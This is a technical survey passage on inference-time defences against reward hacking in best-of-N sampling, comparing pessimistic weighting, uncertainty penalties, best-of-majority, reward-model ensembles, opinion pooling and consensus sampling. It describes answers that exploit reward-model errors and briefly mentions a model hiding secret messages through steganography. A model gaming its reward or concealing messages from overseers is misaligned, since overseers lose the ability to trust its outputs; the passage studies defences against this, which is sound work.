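For the exponential weights, the approximations would have put the factors in the wrong order, at 3.5 for κ = 10 and 1.5 for κ = 0.1. With unlimited samples, the bound favours exponential weights when ε is below about 0.46 at κ = 10, but only when it is below about 0.05 at κ = 0.1. In this calculation, pessimism is more valuable when high scores are rare, the opposite of the rule in Best-of-Tails. This makes sense because a method that favours common answers barely has to move away from the base policy.

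The formula also uses the same ε for every value of κ, so the analysis doesn't include the relationship that would make caution necessary, in which errors among high scores are larger when there are more of those scores.

### Results against best-of-N and InferenceTimePessimism

Hsu and colleagues tested the method on GSM8K, MATH and the mathematics and chemistry questions of MMLU, with three base policies and four reward models of 1.4 to 8 billion parameters. They generated 4,096 answers for each prompt and drew samples of 1 to 1,024 from them, averaging the results over ten trials. They also tested open-ended instructions from AlpacaFarm, with AlpacaRM as the gold model.

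The results appear as curves, without a table of scores, so the size of the improvement is hard to state. Best-of-N and soft best-of-N typically rose and then fell as N grew, while the pessimistic method levelled off early. Best-of-Tails beat all of them in some combinations of model, reward model and benchmark, such as Mistral-7B with a 2-billion-parameter reward model on MATH. In others it only matched the better of the two extremes, which was best-of-N for Llama-3-3B on MMLU and the pessimistic method for Gemma-2-2B on GSM8K.

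If the pessimistic baseline used the linear weight as the paper gives it, without the threshold, its early levelling off is weak evidence about InferenceTimePessimism. Also, no baseline used a single intermediate α for all prompts, so the improvement may come entirely from selecting at a moderate strength rather than from adapting to each prompt.

### How reliable a tail estimate can be

The standard error of the estimated κ is about κ/√K. With 36 answers, K is 6 and the standard error is 41% of κ. If the true κ equals κ₀, the intended α is 1.5, but 95% of estimates would give an α between 1.27 and 1.66. With 1,024 answers, that range narrows to 1.41 to 1.58. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate can be noisy below about 50 samples and that a score distribution with several peaks can mislead it.

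The running example has such peaks. Suppose a sample of 100 contains no exploit, so the estimate uses the top ten scores. The estimate is 1.6 if the sample has exactly ten good answers but 0 if it has eleven, because the top eleven scores are then equal. One more good answer therefore switches the method from strong pessimism to full optimism. Real scores rarely tie, so the jump would be less abrupt. A sample of 36 would include an exploit only 3.5% of the time, so the estimate would usually contain no information about the answers that cause the harm.

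The estimate also depends on R_max. If the developer in the 16-answer example had assumed a maximum twice as high, the same answers would have given an estimate of 0.11 instead of 0.81. Setting κ₀ to the median over prompts offsets part of this change.

Zhou found similar problems when estimating the tails of toxicity scores for four language models. With 2,000 prompts, which left 100 scores in the top 5%, adding noise to one model's inputs seemed to raise its tail index from 0.69 to 0.97. With 30,000 prompts, the difference shrank from 0.28 to 0.009. The choice of scale mattered even more. Scores expressed as probabilities between 0 and 1 gave indices of 0.9 to 1.2, which would indicate very heavy tails. After a logarithmic transformation removed the bounds, the indices were between −0.18 and 0, which indicates light tails.

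Zhou calculates that detecting a difference of 0.10 between two tail indices takes at least 1,570 tail scores from each, or about 31,400 answers. Zhou used a different estimator and did not study reward models, so these figures are only a rough guide here, but Best-of-Tails uses only 32 tail scores per prompt at N = 1,024. Applying the same calculation to the errors instead of the scores would require true rewards for all 31,400 answers.

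## Penalising scores that cannot be trusted

The methods so far treat two answers with the same score alike. If a developer can tell that one of the scores is less reliable, another option is to subtract a penalty from each score and return the answer with the highest

r̂(y) − γ·U(y),

where U(y) estimates the uncertainty of the score and the weight γ sets the strength of the penalty. At γ = 0 this is best-of-N. If the penalty is large enough to cover the reward model's error, the reduced score is a lower confidence bound, meaning a value that the true reward is very unlikely to fall below.

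Suppose γ·U is at least as large as the reward model's error on every answer in the sample. The true reward of the returned answer is then at least its reduced score, which is at least as high as the reduced score of any other answer y. The reduced score of y is at least r*(y) − 2γ·U(y), so the returned answer's true reward is at most 2γ·U(y) below that of a good answer y. This bound depends only on the uncertainty about the good answer, however much the reward model overrates the others.

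In the running example, exploits score 1 and good answers score 0.9, so a good answer wins if the exploit's penalty exceeds the good answer's by more than 0.1. A valid lower confidence bound would need to penalise exploits by 1, because their scores are too high by that much, but this is about ten times the difference needed to choose correctly. If the difference is above 0.1, true reward rises to 0.90 as N grows, slightly above the quantilizer's best result. If it is only 0.09, best-of-1,000 still has a true reward of 0.33.

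This calculation assumes that all answers of one kind get the same penalty. If penalties vary at random, the change is more gradual, and the randomness acts as a hedge. Soft best-of-N is equivalent to adding independent Gumbel noise to every score and returning the highest. At λ = 15 the noise has a standard deviation of 0.086. A penalty that varied in this way, with no relation to the reward model's errors, would raise the true reward of best-of-1,000 from 0.33 to 0.85. So an improvement over best-of-N at large N doesn't show that the uncertainty estimate detects exploits.

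### Uncertainty from repeated ratings

One simple uncertainty estimate is the spread of several independent ratings of the same answer. Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DARC*, consider K answers with n ratings each, on a scale from a to b. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true average rating of every answer is at least

m − c·s·√(ln(K/δ)/n) − c·(b − a)·ln(K/δ)/n,

where m and s are the mean and standard deviation of its ratings and c is a constant. The last term is the same for all answers, so the choice depends only on the mean minus a multiple of the spread. As an absolute guarantee, the bound needs many ratings. With standard constants, 100 answers, 10 ratings each and δ = 5%, the last term alone is more than twice the length of the rating scale.

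Their main selection rule uses the entropic value, −(1/η)·ln E[exp(−η·R)], where R is the rating of a random person and η sets how strongly the rule avoids risk. Suppose everyone rates one answer 0.7, while 80% of people rate another 1 and the rest rate it 0. The second answer has the higher average, 0.8, but at η = 2 its entropic value is 0.59, below the first answer's 0.7, so the rule picks the first. A developer can also exclude answers whose entropic value is too far below their average rating.

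Zou and colleagues report that the method reduces disagreement and very poor outcomes while average quality stays competitive. Repeated human ratings are rarely available in deployment, so they use the spread of a reward model's scores under small perturbations instead. They don't claim that their guarantee carries over to this substitute. If the reward model gives an exploit a score of 1 under every perturbation, the spread is zero, so the exploit receives no penalty.

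### Uncertainty estimates from the reward model itself

Statisticians call uncertainty that comes from limited training data epistemic. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares four ways of estimating it for reward models. Two of them measure disagreement within an ensemble, and a third repeats the calculation with random parts of the network switched off. The fourth, a Bayesian linear head, calculates

U = √(zᵀ·H⁻¹·z),

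where z is the list of internal features from which the model computes its score. The matrix H summarises how these features differed between preferred and rejected answers in training. U is large when z points in a direction in which the training pairs rarely differed.

The researchers trained reward models on three datasets of roughly 62,000 to 273,000 comparisons and tested them on RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs with known preferences. Each model produced an interval around every score. A prediction counted as confident if the two answers' intervals didn't overlap, and the ranking rewarded confident correct predictions and penalised confident wrong ones.

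No method was consistently best. The Bayesian head came first in most settings but did worse than an ensemble of small scoring heads when both were trained on the UltraFeedback dataset. Both methods did much better when they started from a model already trained to score answers than from a general language model. Model size and starting point mattered more than the choice of method, though the gains shrank as models grew, which *RewardUQ* attributes to overconfidence in larger models. The predicted preference probabilities typically differed from the observed frequencies by less than 10 percentage points on average.

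The study didn't test whether the estimates improve best-of-N. Good results on ordinary pairs don't show that they do, because rare exploits hardly affect the average, just as they hardly affect ranking accuracy.

Epistemic uncertainty also shrinks with more training data, even if the data are biased. Suppose annotators don't check whether cited references exist, and prefer replies that include them. More comparisons then reduce the reward model's uncertainty without correcting the wrong preference.

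### Caution

Yu and colleagues presented a different estimate at the ICLR conference in 2026. Their method, caution, penalises answers that look unfamiliar. It has four steps:

1. Generate typical answers with the base policy. In the experiments, these were up to 5,000 answers to training questions from GSM8K.
2. Pass them through the first layers of the reward model (ten in the main experiments) and record the resulting internal state.
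3. Train a second network, the predictor, to reproduce that state.
4. For each new answer, take the squared distance between the predicted and actual states as U, and return the answer with the highest reduced score.

The predictor should be accurate on answers like those it has seen and inaccurate on others. This reverses "curiosity" in reinforcement learning, where an agent earns a bonus for prediction errors so that it explores unfamiliar situations. Training needs prompts but no human labels, and the penalty takes about as much computation as the score.

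In their experiments, Yu and colleagues put the score and the penalty on the same scale and combine them with a mixing weight that runs from 0 (score only) to 1 (penalty only). The best weight on GSM8K was 0.8, so the penalty counted four times as much as the score.

### What the theorem about caution assumes

Yu and colleagues prove that caution beats best-of-N in a simplified model in which each answer is a list of d normally distributed features. The true reward is a linear function of the features that depends only on a subspace V with far fewer than d dimensions. The proxy reward is also linear and equals the true reward inside V, so its errors come entirely from the part of an answer outside V. The predictor learns only from answers inside V, and its error on a new answer approximates the size of the part outside V.

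With a large enough penalty weight, the gap between the chosen answer's true reward and the highest true reward in the sample doesn't grow with N, whereas for best-of-N it grows in proportion to √(ln N).

The proof also requires the features inside V to be independent of those outside it, an assumption the theorem doesn't state. The reward model's errors are then normal and independent of the true reward, and best-of-N never declines under such errors. The theorem therefore covers a case where best-of-N improves too slowly but no reward hacking occurs.

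The benefit of caution also depends on the number of dimensions outside V. Suppose that true reward and error both have a standard deviation of 1. Among 1,000 answers, the highest true reward is 3.2 on average, and best-of-N obtains 2.3. If only one dimension lies outside V, caution with the smallest weight the theorem allows obtains about 3.1. With 1,000 equally variable dimensions outside V, it obtains about 2.1, less than best-of-N, because most of the penalty reflects features that don't affect the score. In this case, the bound in the proof guarantees an advantage over best-of-N only once N exceeds about e^5,800.

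The supporting result for a linear predictor has a gap as well. It requires the predictor to have many more outputs than V has dimensions, but the number of outputs should be compared with the number of dimensions outside V. If the predictor has fewer outputs than that, some unfamiliar answers cause no prediction error. The proof also assumes that the predictor imitates a randomly initialised network. In the experiments, this version performed much worse than one based on the reward model's internal state.

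### Results on GSM8K, MATH-500 and BIG-Bench Hard

The main experiments used the language model Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the OASST reward model and up to 512 samples. The predictor was trained only on GSM8K answers. MATH-500 therefore tests it on harder mathematics, and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, tests it on another subject.

| Benchmark | Selection by | Accuracy at the best N | Accuracy at N = 512 |
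|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Score only | 79.3% | 71.5% |
| GSM8K | Penalty only | 81.3% | 80.3% |
| GSM8K | Both | 82.6% | 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | Score only | 11.5% | 8.5% |
| MATH-500 | Penalty only | 13.6% | 11.9% |
| MATH-500 | Both | 12.3% | 10.1% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Score only | 17.3% | 1.7% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Penalty only | 22.9% | 22.1% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Both | 18.5% | 11.0% |

On GSM8K, caution beat best-of-N by 9.6 percentage points at N = 512 and by 3.3 points when each method used its best N. Yu and colleagues also report a relative gain of 15.5%, but this compares caution at its best N with best-of-N at N = 512. They describe accuracy as rising throughout, although it fell by 1.5 points from its peak. The 3.3-point gain over a well-tuned best-of-N is still notable, because the chi-squared method showed no clear gain of this kind in its own experiments.

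On the other two benchmarks, the penalty worked better without the score. Selecting by penalty alone returns the most familiar answer, which is a sensible fallback if the reward model is useless. But this result doesn't show that the penalty can identify which high scores are wrong. The paper's baselines don't include majority voting, which also favours typical answers.

A comparison on GSM8K gives some evidence that the penalty contains more than random variation. When the predictor imitated a random network instead of the reward model's internal state, accuracy at N = 512 did not exceed 74.9% at any mixing weight, compared with 81.0% for caution. As the weight of the random-network penalty rose from 0 to 0.8, accuracy fell slightly at the best N and rose at N = 512, roughly as expected from a mostly uninformative penalty.

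The largest predictors had about half the reconstruction error of the small ones, but they were not better detectors. Accuracy at N = 512 was 78.4% to 80.2% with the largest predictors, compared with 81.3% to 82.2% with the small ones. Yu and colleagues suggest that a strong predictor also reconstructs unfamiliar answers well. Prediction error is therefore a useful sign of uncertainty only if the predictor fails on unfamiliar answers, and a developer can't check this from its training error.

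The paper also compares several hedges on the same GSM8K questions. Caution held up better at large N than chi-squared regularisation, soft best-of-N and best-of-Poisson. Adding caution to any of these three made it about as stable as caution alone. However, the paper's list of settings omits the other hedges' strengths, which heavily affect their results.

### Similarity to the other samples

Jinnai and colleagues proposed regularised best-of-N in 2024, which needs no predictor. It adds to each score a weight times the answer's average similarity to the other samples, so an answer unlike the rest needs a higher score to win. This takes about 500,000 comparisons for 1,000 answers, and the number grows with the square of N. Yu and colleagues consider this impractical even for moderate N.

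In the running example, the result depends on what good answers resemble. Suppose first that two answers have similarity 1 if they are the same kind and 0 otherwise. With many samples, the average similarity is 0.001 for exploits, 0.1 for good answers and 0.899 for mediocre ones. Good answers outscore exploits only if the weight is above 1.01, but mediocre answers outscore good ones at any weight above 0.50, so no weight makes the method return a good answer.

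Now suppose that good and mediocre answers have a similarity of 0.8 to each other and only 0.2 to exploits. Any weight between 0.16 and 2.5 then selects a good answer. The penalty therefore works if good answers are improved versions of ordinary ones and exploits are unlike both, but it fails if good answers take a different approach from ordinary ones.

In their 2025 evaluation, Ichihara and colleagues showed that regularising the selection corresponds to maximising the reward under the worst of a set of possible score errors, although their guarantee covers only a randomised version. In their experiments, a much simpler method that regularises by sentence length did better than the earlier regularisers. Some of the benefit of comparing whole answers may therefore come from simple features such as length.

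### Trusting the reward model only on frequent answers

For questions with a definite answer, *Best-of-Majority* groups the N samples by final answer, discards every group whose share of the samples is below a threshold α, and submits the k remaining answers with the highest scores. As in the argument for the chi-squared penalty, only rare answers can have large errors, and an answer with probability at least α can have an error of at most ε/√α. The squared errors of k such answers add up to at most ε²/α, so the smallest error among them is at most ε/√(α·k).

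Theorem 5.1 assumes a single best answer, which the base policy produces with probability 1/C. With α = 3/(4C), the regret is at most the error in the best answer's own score plus two terms of order

√(C·ε²/k) and C·exp(−N/(32C)).

The last term covers samples in which the observed frequencies are misleading. Theorem 6.1 shows that when C is at least 2k, no method can improve on this worst-case guarantee by more than a constant factor. But the threshold depends on C, which depends on how often the base policy answers that prompt correctly.

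If each kind of answer in the running example is treated as one final answer, the recommended threshold is 7.5%. With 100 samples, the method has a true reward of 0.82, because about a fifth of such sets contain fewer than eight good answers and the method then returns a mediocre one. With 1,000 samples, its true reward is 0.90, compared with 0.33 for best-of-N. A threshold of 1% would offer no protection at N = 100, since a single exploit makes up 1% of the set.

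Majority voting returns the most frequent answer, so it can fail even when a perfect reward model is available. If the right answer makes up 20% of samples and one wrong answer makes up 40%, voting almost always returns the wrong one when N is large. Best-of-majority with a threshold of 15% would keep both answers and choose between them by reward score.

In the experiments, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 generated the solutions and AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for mathematics, scored them. On MATH-500, with 500 samples and one submission per problem, best-of-N solved 83.6% of problems, majority voting 86.4%, and best-of-majority between 86.0% and 87.4%, depending on the threshold. Best-of-majority and majority voting therefore differed by at most five of the 500 problems. With ten submissions, all the methods solved about 90%. On competition problems from AIME24, the accuracy of best-of-N tended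 to fall as the number of samples rose from 100 to 2,000, while best-of-majority was ahead from 200 samples onwards, and its accuracy did not fall significantly.

Part of the gain may come from how these experiments scored each final answer. The researchers averaged the scores of all solutions that reached the same answer. If the noise in the scores is independent, averaging 100 of them reduces it to a tenth, while an answer reached only once gets no reduction. The highest averages therefore tend to belong to rare answers. Removing rare answers would help here even if the reward model did not systematically overrate them.

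The method is hard to apply to open-ended tasks. If all N sampled essays are different, each has a frequency of 1/N, so the threshold removes all of them or none.

### Whether exploits look unusual

The methods based on familiarity, similarity and frequency all assume that exploits are less typical than good answers. The examples that Yu and colleagues print support this only in a narrow sense. The GSM8K instructions asked for the final number after a special marker. In each printed example of reward hacking, the reward model gave a high score to a long, wrong solution without the marker, while the answer that caution selected was correct and had the marker. In one case, the penalty moved the top-scoring answer from first to 996th out of 1,000.

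A short program that looks for the marker would also have rejected these wrong solutions. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that on easier problems, where most answers contain the right number, the penalty helps by filtering out badly formatted ones. The experiments are therefore good evidence that caution detects departures from a standard format, but less evidence that it would detect an invented reference in a reply with the usual format.

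Reward models are unreliable on answers unlike their own training data, but caution measures how much an answer differs from the base policy's answers. Yu and colleagues use the base policy's answers as a practical substitute for the reward model's training data. If the base policy often produces a kind of answer that is missing from the reward model's training data, the predictor is still trained on it, so caution does not register it as unusual. Among 5,000 training answers, an exploit that makes up 0.1% of the base policy's answers appears about five times, but one that makes up 10% appears about 500 times. A base policy trained against the same reward model may well exploit it that often.

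The next table shows how the running example's results change when exploits are common or good answers are rare. Mediocre answers make up the rest in each case. Both selection methods use 1,000 samples, and best-of-majority has a 5% threshold.

| Exploits | Good answers | True reward of a random answer | Best-of-N | Best-of-majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10% | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.90 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.49 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
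| 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 0% | 0.5% | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

When exploits are as common as good answers, frequency can't separate them, and the method returns an exploit every time. This is consistent with the theorem, because a common exploit makes ε large and the bound on regret useless. When good answers are rare, the threshold discards them along with any exploits. That avoids the collapse in the third row, but in the fourth it lowers true reward by 0.40 with no benefit. Hard problems, for which developers most want to draw many samples, are likely to resemble the last two rows.

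A threshold of 0.3% would raise the true reward in the third row to 0.78, because exploits are still rarer than good answers there. But it would lower the true reward in the first row to 0.83, so the best threshold varies from prompt to prompt.

Counting final answers protects better than a quantilizer in one case, when exploits lead to many different wrong results. Suppose exploits make up 5% of answers, split evenly among 50 wrong results at 0.1% each. A quantilizer is exposed to the full 5%, whereas best-of-majority checks each result's frequency separately and removes all 50.

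Before relying on a penalty, a developer can test whether exploits receive larger penalties than good answers. The procedure described earlier for tuning N, which checks only the answers that set a new high score in each large batch, would also find exploits for this test. The developer can then compare the exploits' penalties with those of the highest-scoring good answers in the same batches. The penalty helps only if the exploits' extra penalty is usually larger than their lead in score.

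## Combining several reward models or several generators

An answer that exploits one reward model's errors will probably get a low score from a second reward model with different errors. A developer can therefore score every answer with several reward models, known as an ensemble, and combine the scores. The developer can also combine several generators, so that no single one determines what the user sees.

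### Three ways to combine scores

The simplest rule takes the mean of the reward models' scores. The worst-case rule takes the lowest score. The variance-penalised rule subtracts a multiple of the scores' variance from their mean, treating disagreement between the models as a sign of uncertainty.

Suppose three reward models all score a good answer 0.9, while an exploit of the first model gets 1, 0 and 0. The exploit's mean score is 0.33, so the good answer wins under every rule. If the first model had scored the exploit 3, its mean would be 1 and it would win under the mean rule. It would still lose under the worst-case rule, because its lowest score would be 0. It would also lose if 0.1 times the variance were subtracted from the mean, because the variance would be 2 and its score would drop to 0.8. But under the worst-case rule, a good answer can lose because a single model underrates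 it. If each of five models independently underrated 20% of good answers, only about a third of good answers would be underrated by none of them.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, review the early experiments. Coste and colleagues (2023) found that the two cautious rules can substantially reduce reward hacking, particularly when the preference labels are noisy. Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) found that reward models that perform similarly on their training distribution can give very different scores once optimisation has moved the language model away from it. Ensembles worked better when their members came from separate pretraining runs than when they differed only in fine-tuning. Even the more diverse ensembles did not eliminate reward hacking, because all members shared some errors.

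In the running example, suppose each reward model overrates 0.1% of answers, and a tenth of these are overrated by every model. The mean rule removes the other nine tenths, so the remaining exploits make up 0.01% of the base policy's answers. True reward then peaks at 0.89 near N = 58, compared with 0.86 at N = 37 for a single reward model. At N = 1,000, it is 0.81 with the ensemble and 0.33 with a single model. With the ensemble, it falls to 0.33 only at N = 10,000, about ten times as many samples as with a single model.

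### Errors that all the reward models share

Afrin and Shihab analyse this limit through the covariance of the errors. Let J reward models have errors with variance σ² and an average correlation φ between pairs. The error of their mean score then has variance

σ²·(1 + (J − 1)·φ)/J.

Suppose J reward models each have error variance σ², and the errors of any two models have correlation φ. If the errors are uncorrelated, averaging the models' scores reduces the error variance to σ²/J, so four models cut it to a quarter. With φ = 0.5, four models cut it only to 0.625·σ², and no number of models can bring it below 0.5·σ². In general, averaging J models reduces the variance as much as averaging J/(1 + (J − 1)·φ) independent ones. At φ = 0.5, that is 1.6 for four models and never more than 2.

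Disagreement between reward models does not measure the error they share. Once any constant offsets between the models are removed, the expected variance between their scores for one answer is σ²·(J − 1)·(1 − φ)/J. For four models with σ = 1, raising the correlation φ from 0 to 0.9 lowers this variance from 0.75 to 0.075 but raises the variance of the mean's error from 0.25 to 0.925, so the models agree more as their average becomes less reliable. A variance penalty therefore gives no protection against an exploit that inflates every model's score by the same amount.

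Analyzing the scores more carefully can't solve this. Suppose every reward model gives a reply with an invented reference one extra point. The scores would be the same if those replies really were one point better and the models had judged them correctly. Afrin and Shihab prove in general that scores alone can't separate shared errors from true reward, so the developer needs outside evidence about true reward.

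That evidence must be accurate. If a noisy judge stands in for the true reward, its noise looks like an error shared by all the reward models, because the developer subtracts the same judgment from every score. The developer can remove this effect by adding a second judge, computing the reward models' errors relative to each judge, and taking the covariance between the two sets of errors. The judges' noise then cancels on average, but only if their mistakes are unrelated to each other and to the reward models' errors. In Afrin and Shihab's data, the scores of two held-out judges had a rank correlation of 0.42 on GSM8K and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so at least one judge was a poor substitute for the true reward on the open-ended prompts.

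### What search does to the remaining error

The finite-search guarantee, Theorem 6, assumes that the tails of the mean score's error are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance v. Ignoring any constant offset in the scores, the chosen answer's score then exceeds its true reward by at most √(2v·ln N) on average. Its true reward falls below that of the best answer in the sample by at most twice that bound on average.

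The second part follows from the first. The chosen answer has the highest mean score, so its error must exceed the best answer's error by at least as much as its true reward falls short. The shortfall is therefore at most the largest error in the sample minus the smallest, and on average each of these is at most √(2v·ln N) in size. For σ = 1 and N = 1,000, the limit on the overestimate is 3.7 for one reward model, 1.9 for four uncorrelated ones, and 2.9 for four with a correlation of 0.5.

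The variance v in the theorem can be much larger than the ordinary variance of the errors. In the running example, the errors have a variance of 0.001, but because they are rare and large, the smallest valid v is about 0.072. With that v, the limit on the overestimate at N = 1,000 is 1.0, and the actual overestimate is 0.63. With the ordinary variance, the formula would give a limit of 0.12, far below the actual overestimate. Estimating the covariance from ordinary samples therefore does not guarantee a valid limit, as Afrin and Shihab acknowledge.

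They also derive a certificate for scores with known limits that makes no assumption about their tails. On GSM8K it was valid but ruled nothing out, because with 80 pairs of answers the allowance for estimation error was about 0.61, while the estimated variance was typically 0.017. A useful certificate would have needed around 100,000 pairs.

### Tests of the covariance analysis

In simulations with normal errors, Afrin and Shihab tried 120 combinations of ensemble size, correlation and N, and no average exceeded its bound. The bound on the shortfall was loose, since the observed shortfall was always below 12% of it.

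They then scored answers from two small language models with real reward models and used a held-out reward model to measure quality. Four reward models from three families were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones. At N = 32, going from one reward model to four cut the overestimate from 1.19 to 0.80 for one language model and from 1.27 to 0.69 for the other. The quality gap between the selected answer and the best sampled answer shrank less, from 1.80 to 1.62 and from 1.72 to 1.45. An ensemble can thus reduce the overestimate more than it improves the selection.

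A more careful test used GSM8K, where a program can check the answers. The researchers took five reward models and tested every subset of them on 32 answers to each problem. The ensemble of all five solved 2.8 percentage points more problems than a single reward model did on average, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8 points. The choice of rule for combining scores made no clear difference. Of 120 test problems, the mean rule solved 12, while the worst-case rule, the variance penalty and a set of weights based on the covariance each solved 13. The single reward model that did best on separate data solved 9. Only about 3% of the language model's answers were correct, so the test had little power to separate the rules.

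### The theoretical case for a large ensemble

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove that under certain conditions the loss does approach zero as the ensemble grows. For the exponentially tilted distribution with a fixed regularisation strength and bounded rewards, the true reward lost by using a proxy is at most a constant times the reward-model error ε. If the developer averages n independently trained reward models, and each has zero expected error on every answer, ε shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The bound on the loss shrinks at the same rate, so halving it takes four times as many models.

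The assumption that the models are right on average excludes shared errors, which ensembles can't remove. The assumption also can't hold for most exploits. If scores lie between 0 and 1 and an answer's true reward is 0, no reward model can score it too low, so the average is right only if every model scores it 0. Monteiro Paes and colleagues leave systematic bias to future work, and their main experiments don't test ensembles. The theorem is therefore best read as a statement about random variation between training runs.

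### Mixing distributions by adding or multiplying

A developer who isn't sure whether best-of-N will help could toss a coin for each prompt and return either a best-of-N answer or a random answer from the base policy. The expected true reward of this mix is a weighted average of the two, so it can never exceed the better one. The alternative is to multiply powers of the two probabilities for each answer,

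π_ref(y)^(1−w)·π_N(y)^w,

where π_N is the best-of-N distribution, and rescale the results to sum to 1. Statisticians call this a logarithmic opinion pool, because it averages the logarithms of the probabilities. The table compares the two kinds of mix in the running example with N = 1,000 and equal weights.

| Distribution | Exploits | Good answers | Mediocre answers | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
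| Base policy | 0.1% | 10% | 89.9% | 0.54 |
| Best-of-1,000 | 63.2% | 36.8% | 0% | 0.33 |
| Random choice between them | 31.7% | 23.4% | 45.0% | 0.44 |
| Logarithmic pool | 11.6% | 88.4% | 0% | 0.80 |

In a product of the base policy and best-of-1,000 distributions, an answer needs a reasonable probability under both. Exploits are rare under the base policy and mediocre answers are almost impossible under best-of-1,000, which leaves mostly good answers. With a weight of only 0.08 on best-of-1,000, the true reward rises to 0.89.

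These figures depend on the ties in the example. If no two answers tie, best-of-N multiplies the base probability of an answer at percentile u by N·u^(N−1). Raising this factor to the power w gives a multiple of u^(w·(N−1)), which has the same form as best-of-N with a smaller N. Pooling the base policy with best-of-N is therefore equivalent to drawing fewer samples. Pooling is more useful when the distributions come from different models.

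### SLOP

*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* extends logarithmic pooling to any number of generators and reward models. SLOP stands for "sharpened logarithmic opinion pool". Each generator contributes the logarithm of the probability it gives an answer, and each reward model contributes its score. The pooled distribution is proportional to exp(w_1·s_1 + … + w_m·s_m), where s_i is the contribution of model i and w_i is its weight. The weights can be negative and don't have to add up to 1.

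Sampling from this distribution directly is impractical, so *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* adapts soft best-of-N:

1. Draw N answers from the first generator.
2. Compute every model's contribution for each answer.
3. Add the weighted contributions and subtract s_1 once, because sampling from the first generator has already counted it once.
4. Return an answer with probability proportional to the exponential of this total. A "hard" version returns the answer with the highest total.

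With one generator at weight 1 and one reward model at weight λ, this is ordinary soft best-of-N. A generator weight above 1 also penalises answers that the generator rarely writes. If each kind of answer in the running example were a single text, a generator weight of 2 and λ = 30 would give a true reward of 0.90, compared with at most 0.85 for the tilted distribution. In practice, though, an exploit can be worded in many ways, and the probability of any one wording depends heavily on its length and style.

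To tune the weights, the developer collects a small calibration set of prompts, with answers and their true rewards. All weights start at 1, and gradient ascent raises the average true reward of the selected answers. Each weight changes in proportion to the covariance, across the answers to a prompt, between the true reward and that model's contribution. The procedure extends HedgeTune from tuning one setting to tuning several, and it has the same weakness when the calibration set contains no exploits.

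A negative weight is useful when a reward model is wrong more often than chance. The researchers tested this on ScienceQA, which consists of multiple-choice science questions, using the image-and-text model LLaVA-1.5-7B and an artificial reward model whose accuracy they controlled. Without the reward model, random sampling answered 63.4% of questions correctly, and always taking the most likely answer got 66.1% right. When the reward model's accuracy was below about 40%, roughly the level of guessing, tuning gave it a negative weight and accuracy rose above these baselines. When they allowed only positive weights, the weight fell to zero and the bad reward model did no harm.

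Correlation can also make a model's best weight negative, even if the model usually favours correct answers. For two-choice questions with normally distributed scores, the best weights are proportional to Σ⁻¹·μ, where μ lists each model's average lead for the correct answer and Σ is the covariance matrix of the leads. If two models have average leads of 1 and 0.2, and their leads each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.5, the best weights are in the ratio 3 to −1. Subtracting some of the weaker model's score cancels part of the error that both share, which raises accuracy from 84.1% for the stronger model alone to 85.5%.

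The main experiment pooled four language models on GSM8K without any reward model. One model generated up to 200 answers, and each answer's score was a weighted combination of its average log-probability per token under all four models. Because of this averaging, the method is soft best-of-N with a tuned score instead of an exact product of the models' probabilities. The researchers tuned the weights on 200 problems and tested them on the other 1,119. The table gives average accuracies for sample sizes from 20 to 200.

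| Generator | One random answer | Best single-score or summed best-of-N | SLOP, sampled | SLOP, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 43.7% | 59.4% | 60.1% | 62.8% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 44.1% | 63.2% | 64.2% | 66.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.6% | 75.5% | 76.1% | 76.9% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5% | 84.5% | 83.9% | 84.3% |

Hard SLOP beat the strongest best-of-N baseline by 1.4 to 3.4 percentage points with the three weaker generators, but gave no gain with Phi-3.5-mini. A single random answer from Phi-3.5-mini was right more often than the answers selected from any of the weaker generators. A developer with access to all four models would do better to generate answers with Phi-3.5-mini than to use it to score the others' answers.

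Weights from the covariance formula were less reliable than tuned weights. With Gemma-3-1B as the generator, the formula gave 43.4% accuracy, no better than a random answer, while setting all four weights to 1 gave 55.5%. The estimated covariance matrix was nearly singular in that case, so small errors in it could change the weights greatly.

### Consensus sampling

SLOP needs true rewards for tuning, but some harms are impossible to recognise in an answer. A model could hide a secret message in an ordinary-looking image, for example, a technique called steganography. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, propose a method for such cases that needs no reward model and no definition of harm. The developer has k generators and assumes that at least s of them are safe, without knowing which. The others may behave in any way at all. Each round has two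 steps:

1. Pick one of the k generators at random and draw an answer y from it.
2. Compute the probability of y under all k generators. Return y with probability equal to the average of the s smallest of these values divided by the average of all k.

If R rounds pass without an accepted answer, the algorithm abstains.

Suppose k = 3 and s = 2. If the three generators give an answer probabilities of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03, the two smallest average 0.015 and all three average 0.02, so the algorithm accepts the answer with probability 0.015/0.02, or 75%. If the probabilities are 0.001, 0.001 and 0.6, it accepts the answer only 0.5% of the time, because almost all of the average probability comes from one generator.

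The proof of the guarantee is short. Step 1 produces y with a probability equal to the average of all k values, and step 2 multiplies this by the acceptance probability. The average of all k values cancels, so the chance of returning y in any one round is at most the average of the s smallest values. Over R rounds it is at most R times as large. Now let U be any set of harmful answers and S any s of the generators. For each answer, the s smallest values have an average no higher than that of the values from S. Adding up over all answers in U gives

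chance of returning a harmful answer ≤ R·(average chance under the generators in S).

Suppose two of three generators give a harmful answer once in a million times, and the third always gives one. The algorithm with R = 10 gives a harmful answer at most once in 100,000 times, while picking a generator at random for each answer would give one a third of the time.

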